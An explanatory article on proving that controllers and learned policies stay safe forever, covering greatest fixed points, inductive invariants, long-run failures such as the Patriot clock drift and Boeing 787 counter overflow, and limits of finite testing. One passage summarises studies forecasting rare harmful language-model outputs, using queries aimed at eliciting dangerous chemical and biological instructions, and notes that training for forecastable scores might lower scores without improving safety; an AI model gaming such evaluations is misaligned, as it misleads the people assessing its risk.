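# Greatest fixed points and safety invariants: proving that a learned policy stays inside a safe set forever

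## Fixed points, consistent sets and what "safe forever" means

A safety invariant is a set of permitted states that a system never leaves once it enters. Engineers use invariants to prove that a controller will keep a machine safe for as long as it runs. Simulation alone usually cannot prove this, because a simulation covers only a finite time. The method was developed in program verification in the 1960s and 1970s, and the underlying theory of fixed points of functions on sets dates back to the 1920s. It applies to any controller whose individual steps people can analyse, including some neural networks, even though nobody can check a neural network line by line like ordinary code.

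The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that the model uses to determine what can happen next. For a water tank with a pump, this means the water level, and also the current pump speed if the pump takes time to slow down, because two tanks at the same level can have different futures if their pumps are running at different speeds. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that picks an action based on what it observes, such as a pump setting based on a gauge reading. A learned policy is trained on data or by trial and error, and is often a neural network. If the policy has a memory, its contents are also part of the state.

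Households draw water in amounts that the policy does not choose. Control engineers call such outside influences *disturbances*. The tank, the pump and the policy, treated as one system, form the *closed loop*. In one step, the closed loop moves from a state s to one of a set of possible next states, Next(s). This set has only one member unless there are disturbances, which may give it many. We ignore how likely each next state is until a later section on probabilities.

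We also have to choose the *safe set* S of permitted states (say, all states with the level below the rim). The remaining states make up the unsafe set. A *run* is an infinite sequence of states, each one a possible next state of the one before. The closed loop is safe forever from a set I of start states if every run that begins in I stays in S at every step. If the real tank can do something that Next leaves out, a proof about Next does not cover it.

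### Safety properties

"Safety" has a narrower technical meaning here than in everyday use. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the term for statements that something will not happen, and "liveness" for statements that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never gives a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually gives an answer.

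Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the safety half into a definition that one can calculate with. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run σ outside the set has a finite opening, its first i states, such that no continuation of that opening belongs to the set. Whatever went wrong has gone wrong by step i, and nothing afterwards can repair it. (They let a program that halts repeat its last state forever, so that every run is infinite. The same convention serves here, and every state has at least one next state.)

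"The run stays in S" fits the definition, because once the run reaches an unsafe state, nothing later can undo the violation. "The tank eventually fills" does not fit, because a tank that has been empty for a week may still fill tomorrow. "The tank fills within an hour" is a safety property, because an observer can see by the end of the hour if it has failed. Some safety properties also depend on the past. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving requests in the order they arrive, which can't be checked by looking only at who is being served now. The usual remedy is to record the relevant part of the past in the state, so that the property can be expressed as a set of permitted states.

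Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a safety proof alone may not establish everything we want from a policy. For example, if low water is permitted, a policy that never switches the pump on may be safe. The following sections do not show that a safe policy is useful.

### The greatest fixed point

Everything rests on one function. It takes a set of states X and returns another set of states:

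F(X) = { s ∈ S : Next(s) ⊆ X }

F(X) is the set of safe states whose next states all lie in X, whatever the disturbance. The formula includes no choice of action because the policy is already part of Next. If the policy were still open, the formula would require only that some action lead into X. Shields, which come later, depend on that version.

A function F on sets is *monotone* if enlarging the input never shrinks the output, meaning that X ⊆ Y implies F(X) ⊆ F(Y). This F is monotone because if all of a state's next states lie in X, they also lie in any Y that contains X. A set X is *consistent* if X ⊆ F(X). For this F, this means every state in X is safe and has all its next states in X. A *fixed point* is a set X with F(X) = X.

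By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone function on the subsets of a set has a greatest fixed point, which contains all the other fixed points and is the union of all consistent sets. The proof is short, and this version follows *Metatheory of Recursive Types*, a chapter of Benjamin Pierce's textbook on programming languages.

Let V be the union of all consistent sets, and let X be any one of them. Since X ⊆ V, monotonicity gives F(X) ⊆ F(V), and since X ⊆ F(X), it follows that X ⊆ F(V). This holds for every consistent X, so V ⊆ F(V), which means V is itself consistent. Monotonicity then gives F(V) ⊆ F(F(V)), so F(V) is also consistent and therefore contained in V. The two inclusions give F(V) = V. Any other fixed point is consistent by definition and therefore lies inside V, so V is the greatest fixed point, written νF.

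The argument uses no facts about the elements of the sets, so it generalises. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved the theorem for every complete lattice, meaning an ordered collection in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of a state space form such a collection, with unions and intersections as the bounds. In a footnote, Tarski dates the version for sets to 1927, in joint work with Bronisław Knaster, and the general version to 1939.

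A corollary is the principle of *coinduction*: if X is consistent, then X ⊆ νF. We can therefore prove that a state belongs to the greatest fixed point by finding one consistent set that contains it, without computing νF.

Suppose X is consistent and a run starts in X. Its first state is safe, and its second state is again in X. By induction on the step number, the run is in X, and hence in S, at every step, even if the run never ends. Since νF is itself consistent, every state in νF is safe forever.

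The converse also holds. Let W be the set of all states from which every run stays safe. Each state s in W is itself safe. If one of its next states were outside W, some run from that next state would reach an unsafe state, and adding s to the front would give an unsafe run from s, contradicting the definition of W. So all next states of s are in W, which makes W consistent, and by coinduction W is contained in νF. Together with the earlier direction, this shows that νF is exactly the set of states from which the system stays safe forever.

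This reasoning is circular. Pierce's chapter calls consistent sets "self-justifying", since each member gets its support from other members. If state 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads back to 0, then 0 is safe because 1 is, 1 because 2 is, and 2 because 0 is. The circularity is harmless for a safety property, which only requires that a run never reach an unsafe state, and a run that goes round this cycle forever never does. The same reasoning fails for a liveness property. It would let us claim that the run from 0 eventually reaches 5 because the run from 1 does, which is false. Liveness proofs therefore need a quantity that eventually runs out. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, proved that programs terminate by attaching to them a quantity that decreases with every command and cannot decrease forever.

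### Ten states, worked in full

Suppose a system has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and no disturbance. Only state 9 is unsafe. Under the policy, the system cycles 0→1→2→0 if it starts in one of those states. If it starts anywhere from 3 to 8, it moves up by one at each step until it reaches 9. What happens after 9 doesn't matter, because F admits only safe states.

One way to find νF is to start from the safe set S and apply F repeatedly. State 8 is safe, but its next state, 9, is not, so F(S) excludes state 8. State 7 leads to 8, so the next application removes 7. The removals continue downward one state at a time.

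| Applications of F | States left | State just removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–8 | |
| 1 | 0–7 | 8 |
| 2 | 0–6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0–5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0–4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0–3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2 | none |

After six applications the set is {0, 1, 2}, and the seventh changes nothing, so {0, 1, 2} is a fixed point. It is the greatest one because S contains every fixed point and, by monotonicity, so does each later set in the table.

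Suppose somebody tests the policy from state 3 and stops after five steps. The run is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Every state in it is safe, so the test passes, but the sixth step takes the system to state 9, which is unsafe. A five-step test from state 0 also passes, and state 0 is safe forever. The number of steps over which somebody tests or proves safety is called the *horizon*, and here it is one step too short to distinguish the two states.

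The table records this exactly. Write Fᵏ(S) for the result of k applications. Then Fᵏ(S) is the set of states that are safe for k steps, meaning that every run from them is in S at steps 0 to k. For k = 0 this is the safe set itself. Suppose it holds for some k. A state belongs to Fᵏ⁺¹(S) when it is safe and all its next states are safe for k steps, which is the same as being safe for k + 1 steps. So it holds for every k. State 3 is in F⁵(S) and not in F⁶(S), as the test showed. (Some authors begin the iteration from the set of all states. Kori, Ascari and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, do so, and their numbering runs one ahead of this one, because the first application of F only produces S.)

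When the state space is finite, the iteration has to stop, since each application before the last removes at least one state. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award paper by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, puts the number of rounds at no more than the number of states. The iteration for a greatest fixed point shrinks from the set of all states, while the one for a least fixed point grows from the empty set. Model checking, the automatic verification of finite systems, grew from this kind of calculation. The *In Memoriam* for Allen Emerson from CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, recounts that Emerson and Edmund Clarke characterised correctness properties of parallel programs by fixed points in a 1980 paper, and that the logic they developed lends itself to algorithms of this sort.

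With infinitely many states, the removals may never end. For a closed loop, the states that survive every round are still exactly νF, because any state outside νF has a run that becomes unsafe at some finite step k, so it is not in Fᵏ(S). This can fail when there are still actions to choose, as a control problem in a later section shows. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, reach the fixed points of any monotone function by continuing the iteration beyond infinitely many steps. This settles the question in theory but is of little help in computing the fixed points.

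The ten states also show that adding one possible transition can remove the whole guarantee. Suppose everything stays the same, except that an outside push can occasionally send the system from state 2 to 3 instead of 0, so Next(2) = {0, 3}. The first six rounds go as before. In the seventh, 2 drops out because 3 has already been removed. Then 1 and 0 drop out in turn, and after nine rounds nothing remains. The greatest fixed point is empty, so no state is safe forever against the worst case. A run from 0 might still circle safely a million times before the push occurs, and a tester who never encountered the push would have no sign that the guarantee was gone.

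### Inductive invariants are the same thing

Researchers in program verification approached the problem from the opposite direction, asking which states a program can reach from its start and whether all of them are permitted. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart and required that whenever control enters a command by a connection whose proposition is true, it leaves by a connection whose proposition is true. By induction on the number of commands executed, each proposition then holds whenever control passes through its connection. Floyd traced the idea to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

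Lamport extended the method to several processes running at once, which can execute in too many possible orders to test exhaustively. The proof must show that the initial state is legitimate and that any step from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state. Lamport's term for the second condition is "consistent". In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credits the fundamental idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft.

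In present-day terms an *inductive invariant* is a set X that meets three conditions:

- X contains every start state (I ⊆ X).
- No step leads out of X (if s ∈ X, then Next(s) ⊆ X).
- X contains only safe states (X ⊆ S).

The last two conditions together are the definition of X ⊆ F(X), so an inductive invariant is exactly a consistent set that contains the start states. From here on, "invariant" means an inductive invariant.

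The textbook presentation uses a least fixed point, which makes the identity hard to see. Let Post(X) be the set of all next states of members of X. The reachable states are the smallest set R with R = I ∪ Post(R), and safety from I means R ⊆ S. The backward presentation uses νF, the largest set X with X = F(X), and safety from I means I ⊆ νF. The two conditions are linked because Post(X) ⊆ Y exactly when X ⊆ {s : Next(s) ⊆ Y}, since both mean that every state in X has all its next states in Y. Post and the function that maps Y to {s : Next(s) ⊆ Y} are therefore called adjoint. Kori and colleagues derive from this that R ⊆ S if and only if I ⊆ νF.

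Cousot and Cousot, in *Reasoning About Program Invariance Proof Methods* (1980), had used the same pairing to show that two established styles of program proof are equivalent: Floyd's, which pushes an assertion forward through a step, and Tony Hoare's, which pulls it back. They argue that the invariance methods known at the time, including Lamport's, all reduce to finding one global invariant. The methods differ in how they cut that invariant into local pieces and attach them to points in the program.

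If the system is safe from I, every invariant lies between R and νF. In the ten-state example with start state 0, both are {0, 1, 2}, so that is the only invariant. If the policy is changed to stay at 8, νF becomes the whole safe set while R is still {0, 1, 2}. Seven sets are then invariants: {0, 1, 2}, {0, 1, 2, 8}, {0, 1, 2, 7, 8}, and so on up to the set of all states below 9. The largest is the easiest to write down, as "the state is not 9". The method is attractive in practice because it allows this choice. In a space with infinitely many states, R may be very intricate, but a proof can use any simpler set that contains R, stays inside S and has no step leading out.

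The property one wants to prove is usually not consistent itself. In the original example the system never reaches 9 from 0, yet the set of all states other than 9 is not an invariant, because it contains 8, and 8 leads to 9. Verifiers call such a property true but not inductive, and they have to strengthen it. Lamport's worked example has the same problem in a more natural setting. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b messages, and a consumer takes them out. Each keeps a counter, and the producer waits when the difference between the counters is b. The claim is that the number n of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b.

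If nothing else is assumed, a single step can make that claim false. A full buffer with a counter difference of 0 satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, but the producer, which goes by the counters, would then add one message too many. The program never reaches this state, but 0 ≤ n ≤ b does not exclude it. Lamport's invariant therefore adds bounds that tie the counter difference to n, with a correction of one for a process that has moved its message but not yet updated its counter. The bounds on n then follow. Most of the work in such proofs is finding the extra conditions, and a learned policy has no human-written program that might suggest them.

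### What counts as evidence

An invariant proves that a system is safe forever from its start states, and a finite run from a start state to an unsafe state proves that it is not. For every closed loop and every set of start states, exactly one of these two kinds of proof exists. If the system is safe, the reachable set R is an invariant, and if it is unsafe, some run reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps.

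A long run in which nothing goes wrong shows only that one run is safe for k steps. If there are no disturbances, this places the start state in Fᵏ(S), but otherwise it doesn't, because other runs from the same state might have failed. Increasing k strengthens the claim, but no value of k makes it a claim about νF.

A finite run can sometimes prove safety forever, however. Starting at 0, the undisturbed ten-state system moves to 1, then 2, then back to 0. With no disturbance, it must keep repeating this cycle. These three steps prove safety forever because the visited states {0, 1, 2} form a consistent set, not because of the length of the run. Similarly, if a state in a system with N states is safe for N steps against every disturbance, it is safe forever, because the iteration has stopped by then.

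In practice N is too large for this purpose. Clarke and colleagues point out that n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, and that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. A controller whose state is only two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ states, and a run of 2⁶⁴ steps at a million steps a second takes more than half a million years. In the same paper, Emerson considers listing states one by one adequate for systems with around a million states. Larger systems need compact descriptions of sets of states, or simplified models.

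Proving an invariant requires examining only single steps, but from every state in the set, including states that no test will ever visit. With a neural network in the loop and real numbers in the state, nobody can check these states one at a time. The standard solution is to use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the system can really reach in a step and perhaps others. If X is consistent when Next(s) is replaced by this larger set, it is also consistent for the real Next(s), because the larger set contains every real next state. However, a failed check is ambiguous, because the step that leaves X may be one the system really takes or an artefact of the approximation.

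Some algorithms look for both kinds of evidence at once. The best known is property-directed reachability (PDR), which Aaron Bradley introduced as IC3 and which has worked well on both hardware and software. Kori, Urabe and colleagues (2022), in *The Lattice-Theoretic Essence of Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, analyse PDR as two searches that use each other's results. One tries to build an invariant, using the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The other tries to build a counterexample, using a theorem usually credited to Stephen Kleene, by which step-by-step iteration reaches the least fixed point of a continuous function (roughly, one that respects the limits of growing chains).

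On the ten states with start state 0, the algorithm works roughly as follows. It keeps a growing list of sets X₀, X₁, X₂, …, where Xⱼ contains at least every state the system can reach in j steps. X₀ is {0}. X₁ starts as a deliberately crude guess, the set of all ten states, which includes the unsafe state 9. State 9 has no predecessor in X₀, since 0 leads only to 1, so the algorithm can cut X₁ down to any set that leaves out 9 and keeps 0 and 1.

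A small cut removes only 9. When the algorithm adds X₂, it finds 9 there again, traces it back to 8 in X₁, removes 8 because it has no predecessor in X₀, and continues piecemeal. A larger cut reduces X₁ to {0, 1, 2} at once. The same cut then works for X₂, so the two neighbouring sets are equal, which makes them an invariant. If the start state is 3 instead, the backward trace from 9 runs through 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to the start state, and the algorithm returns the failing run. The algorithm uses each failed attempt at a counterexample to choose a cut, which narrows the search for the next one. The theory does not specify how much to cut, so the choice is heuristic.

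In their 2023 paper, Kori, Ascari and colleagues change the backward half to use over-approximations of the sets Fᵏ(S), the states that are safe for k steps. Their algorithm reports a violation when a start state falls outside one of these over-approximations. They prove that its answers are correct and that it never repeats a configuration. They cannot prove that it always finishes, because the underlying question is not always decidable, but they identify a class of heuristics with which it always finishes when the system is unsafe.

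## Failures that appear only after long running

The ten-state system passes a five-step test when started in state 3, but fails at the sixth step. Two incidents in conventional control software followed the same pattern, except that the failures came after hundreds of thousands or billions of steps. Neither program was learned from data, and engineers could read every line of both, but the faults still reached working machines.

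### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery was guarding the air base there but did not engage the Scud. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

Once the radar has detected a likely Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look and ignores everything outside a region around that point, called the "range gate". The prediction needs the time in seconds, but the clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart, and the program converted this count to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, so the result was slightly too low. The published figures imply an error of about 95 billionths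 of a second per tick, which matches cutting off the expansion of one tenth after 23 binary places. The error grows in proportion to the count, and the gate drifts with it.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

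The Army's Patriot office told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50% or more, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The battery at the air base had been running for over 100 hours.

The hidden state variable is c, the number of ticks since the last restart. A test that begins with a restart and lasts less than 20 hours never reaches a bad value of c, so it passes however many targets it includes. Short tests would have seemed reasonable because the designers had meant the Patriot to move around Europe and shoot at aircraft, running for only a few hours at any one site.

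An invariance proof would have had to deal with c explicitly. Twenty hours is 720,000 ticks, so let the safe set be all states with c < 720,000. This set contains the start state, c = 0, and only safe states, but it is not an invariant because a step leads out of it, from 719,999 to 720,000. Strengthening the candidate by removing 719,999 doesn't help, because 719,998 then leads out of the set. The same problem recurs after each removal, down to 0, which leaves the greatest fixed point empty.

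Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. If the crew restarts it whenever c reaches 288,000 (eight hours), no step leads out of the set of counts from 0 to 288,000, and the gate stays close enough to the target. But the crew is now part of the closed loop, and the proof holds only if they keep restarting the computer on time. Army officials presumed that nobody ran a battery for very long. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

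The proof attempt fails because of the clock error, as it should, only if its model of a step includes the 24-bit arithmetic. If the model treats one tenth as exact, the clock error stays at zero and the check succeeds, but the proof does not apply to the real computer, which rounds one tenth to 24 bits.

### The Boeing 787's generators

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units has a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units, which serve the engine generators, start at the same time and stay on, they fail at the same time and the aircraft loses all its alternating current, even in flight.

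The directive gives neither the size of the counter nor its tick rate, but the figure fits a common design, a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, so it overflows after 2³¹ ticks:

2³¹ × 0.01 s = 21,474,836.48 s ≈ 248.55 days

On this reading, the hidden state variable is again a count since the last restart, and the proof fails at the same condition because the state 2³¹ − 1 is safe but its next state is not. Any test that begins at power-up and lasts less than 248 days will pass. Having four units does not help, because redundancy protects against independent faults, and four counters that started together always hold the same number.

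The 120-day rule works the same way as restarting the Patriot. An airline could miss one power-down without reaching the overflow at 248 days, since two intervals total only 240. In 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the rule with a requirement to install new software.

The Patriot's gate was measurably off target long before the system lost a Scud, but there is no such warning before a counter overflows, because the unit works as well on day 247 as on day 1.

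### How long the tests of learned policies are

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train policies by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping down a *cost* that the simulator assigns to unsafe events such as collisions or speeding. They test these policies in short episodes. In Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark for continuous control, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses episodes of 1,000 steps and resets the environment after each one. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) lists limits of 500 steps for navigation and 1,000 for locomotion, and averages its evaluations over 10 episodes. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, uses 128 evaluation episodes. Its four-legged robot acts every 0.05 seconds, so 1,000 steps last 50 seconds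 in simulation.

Most of these evaluations allow some failures. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, a limit also common in Safety-Gymnasium. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly counts a navigation policy with an average cost of 23.3 as feasible. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object that no catastrophic failure is acceptable in a safety-critical application, and they also report the share of episodes with no violations.

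By that measure, many policies fail within the episode. On a task in which a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, Wagner and colleagues' method completes 68% of episodes without a violation. The best of the ten methods they compare it with reaches 88%, but with negative reward, so it is not doing the task. Results are much better on some speed-limit tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, their method's share of episodes without a violation rounds to 100%, but its average cost is 0.00028, so some violations must have occurred. Known violations are enough to show that a policy is not safe forever, but it is harder to judge a policy that has none on record.

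### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in any one run with probability p, and n independent runs have all been clean. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. A policy with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

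| Clean runs | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A record of 10,000 clean episodes of 1,000 steps each bounds the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 per episode. At that rate, the highest the record allows, the next 10,000 episodes would contain three failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance of at least one failure in those episodes at about one half. Bounding the chance of any failure in the next 10,000 episodes at 5% by testing alone would take about 580,000 clean episodes.

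We cannot tell from the record whether the policy will ever fail over an unlimited number of further episodes. Any failure rate above zero makes a failure certain eventually, and no finite n brings the upper bound on that rate down to zero.

### Too few runs, and runs too short

The bound on the probability of failing within the first 1,000 steps shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. However many 1,000-step episodes are run, none of them includes step 1,001, so they don't show how the policy behaves if it keeps running.

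If the risk is the same at every step, we can pool the episodes into 10 million clean steps and conclude that the risk per step is at most 3 in 10 million. The random models in a later section make this assumption. The generator control unit shows what can go wrong without it. The unit overflows on day 248, but at a hundred ticks a second, a 1,000-tick test lasts ten seconds. Every such test from power-up passes, which shows only that the unit does not fail in its first ten seconds.

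Faster simulators mostly make it possible to do more runs rather than longer ones. The benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues reaches about a million steps a second on some tasks by simulating thousands of environments in parallel. If that total is split equally among 2,000 environments, each advances 500 steps a second, so a single run of 2³¹ steps takes about 50 days.

Resetting the simulation between episodes also hides these failures, just as restarting the Patriot cleared its clock error. Anything that builds up slowly, such as an error in a robot's position estimate or drift in a neural network's memory, returns to its starting value before it can do harm. A tester who knows which variable builds up can start the run with it already at a value it would reach only after a long time. With the counter set to 2³¹ − 1, the overflow appears in a single step, which is also how an invariance proof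 finds it. But a trained network's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, and it may not be obvious which of them accumulate or what values they can reach after a year.

### The case for testing

Both incidents also show the value of testing, since measurement found both faults. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots and detected the drift two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. US commanders had recorders too, but decided not to use them for fear of causing a shutdown. Boeing found the counter problem in laboratory testing. A test runs the real machine with its real arithmetic, so it doesn't rely on a model of the machine's steps, which could be wrong. The rule of three requires only independent runs drawn in the same way as the runs of interest, so it can also be used without knowing the dynamics.

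Besides a pass or fail result, a test can also provide data for predicting later failures. The Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift is proportional to time, simple linear extrapolation gives a 50% shift after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to make this calculation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a similar idea to forecast language model failures too rare to appear in a test. A query that produces a harmless answer today might produce a harmful one on another try, so Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability p(x) of a harmful answer for each test query x. These probabilities vary between queries even if every answer in the test was harmless, and the forecast uses the ten highest.

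The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. It fits a line to the top ten scores and extends it. Suppose one test query in 100 has p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has p above 1%. From the first threshold to the second, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, about two thirds of its value. On a straight line, it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. So the worst query in 10,000 should have p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

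Jones and colleagues tried this on queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within that range, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The rule of three is far less informative, since 900 clean answers would only bound the failure rate at about 1 in 300.

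The extra information comes from extra assumptions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay straight out to the deployment size, and the test set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. They checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case they picked to illustrate a large error.

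They also built a case in which the second assumption usually fails. An agent trained by reinforcement learning crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grid layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has roughly an 87% chance of containing no such layout, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. The scores on harmless layouts lie on a line unrelated to the traps. In response, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the agent itself to make the forecast accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14. They warn that training this way might lower a model's scores without making it safer.

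Other methods look for rare failures directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers use a form of importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the cases from the stage before, four stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generate their artificial prompts from random numbers, and they present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a failure will happen in use.

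Replaying real traffic avoids artificial prompts. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write its own. They used the results to estimate how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5, and by a factor of around 10 at worst. This is strong evidence about common failures, but OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and past traffic may differ from what users send to a more capable model. The method mostly replays one response at a time, so it would not catch a problem that builds up over many of the new model's own responses.

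All these methods extrapolate from a small number of inputs to a large one, not from short runs to long ones. One could try to extrapolate over time by recording a score every hour, fitting a line to the scores and extending it. This would have worked for the Patriot, whose drift was visible and proportional to time. For the generator control unit, a score based on electrical output would have stayed flat for 248 days, so extending the line would not have predicted the failure.

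## Safe for every finite horizon but not forever: Bertsekas's control problem

The Patriot, the generator control units and the simulated robots all ran with fixed policies. When a designer is still choosing the actions, it may be possible to keep a system safe for any finite number of steps but not forever, as the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas showed in 1972. He asked when feedback, meaning actions chosen in response to the current state, can keep an uncertain system in a given region forever. His controller has exact measurements of the state and is designed using the set of possible disturbances, but not their probabilities.

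### The recursion with the actions left open

Write Next(s, a) for the set of possible next states when the controller takes action a in state s. The function F from the first section then becomes

C(X) = { s ∈ S : Next(s, a) ⊆ X for some permitted action a }

A set X is a *controlled invariant set* if X ⊆ C(X), meaning that every state in X is safe and has an action that keeps the system in X whatever the disturbance. C is monotone, so it has a greatest fixed point νC, which is the largest controlled invariant set. Bertsekas proved that νC contains exactly the states from which some controller can keep the system safe forever. A controller that chooses actions based only on the current state can do this as well as one whose rule changes over time.

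Applying C to the safe set k times gives Cᵏ(S), the states from which a controller can keep the system in S for k steps. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) had already worked out this finite case in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*. They treat the disturbance as an opponent, Nature, who sees each action before responding. When the disturbance is simply added to the state, each backward step first shrinks the target set so that no disturbance can push a state from the smaller set out of the original. It then finds the safe states from which some action reaches the smaller set.

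Suppose the state is a single number x, safe between −2 and 2, and the next state is 2x + u + w. The controller picks u between −1 and 1, and the disturbance w lies between −0.2 and 0.2. To guarantee that the next state satisfies |x| ≤ r, the controller needs |2x + u| ≤ r − 0.2. It can achieve this if |2x| ≤ r − 0.2 + 1, or |x| ≤ (r + 0.8)/2. Repeating this calculation from r = 2 gives half-widths of 1.4, 1.1, 0.95, 0.875 and so on, halving the distance to 0.8 each time. Starting at x = 0.9, even with the best actions, the worst disturbances move the state to 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and then 2.4, so a controller can guarantee safety for three steps but not four.

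The recursion never finishes here, but it converges to the correct set. At x = 0.8, the action u = −1 takes the state to at most 0.8, so a controller can keep it in the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 forever.

### When the limit is wrong

In the following system, the limit wrongly includes the start state. From that state, the controller picks any whole number n. A counter is set to n and falls by one at each step, and the system fails on the step after the counter reaches 0. The controller can stay safe for k steps by picking an n of at least k. But the counter eventually reaches 0 for every n, so no choice is safe forever.

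| Applications of C | States left |
|---|---|
| 0 | start, 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| 1 | start, 1, 2, 3, … |
| 2 | start, 2, 3, … |
| k | start, k, k + 1, … |
| the limit (states left for every k) | start |
| one more, applied to the limit | none |

The start state survives every finite round because it can always move to some counter value that is still in the set. No counter value survives every round, so after all the finite rounds only the start state is left, and one more application removes it. For every test length there is a policy that passes, but every policy fails some longer test. Training policies against longer and longer tests would therefore produce larger and larger values of n, but never a safe policy.

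Bertsekas's own counterexample is a system on the number line with no disturbance. The safe set is the interval from −2 to 2 together with four isolated points, −6, −5, 5 and 6. From any state strictly between −1 and 1, every action sends the system either to 1 or higher or to a point below −1. From a distance e > 0 beyond 1 or −1, a controller can keep the state in the safe set for k steps only if e ≤ 2⁻ᵏ. From exactly 1 or −1, it can't do so for even one step. So a controller that starts between −1 and 1 can keep the state safe for any chosen finite number of steps by moving it to a point close enough above 1, but no choice of point keeps it safe forever.

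The points 5 and −5 lead into the interval, while a controller can hold 6 and −6 forever. The limit of the recursion consists of all four points and the open interval from −1 to 1, but νC is only {−6, 6}. At state 5, a single action is right for every finite horizon, because the impossible choice comes only after the state enters the interval. If the four points are left out of the safe set, νC is empty, but the whole interval still passes every finite test.

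As with the countdown, applying C again after taking the limit corrects the answer. This removes the interval, then 5 and −5. Cousot and Cousot's transfinite iteration does this in general, and *On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014) proves a similar result for problems where the controller minimises a cost. According to *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013), the number of applications needed can be uncountably infinite.

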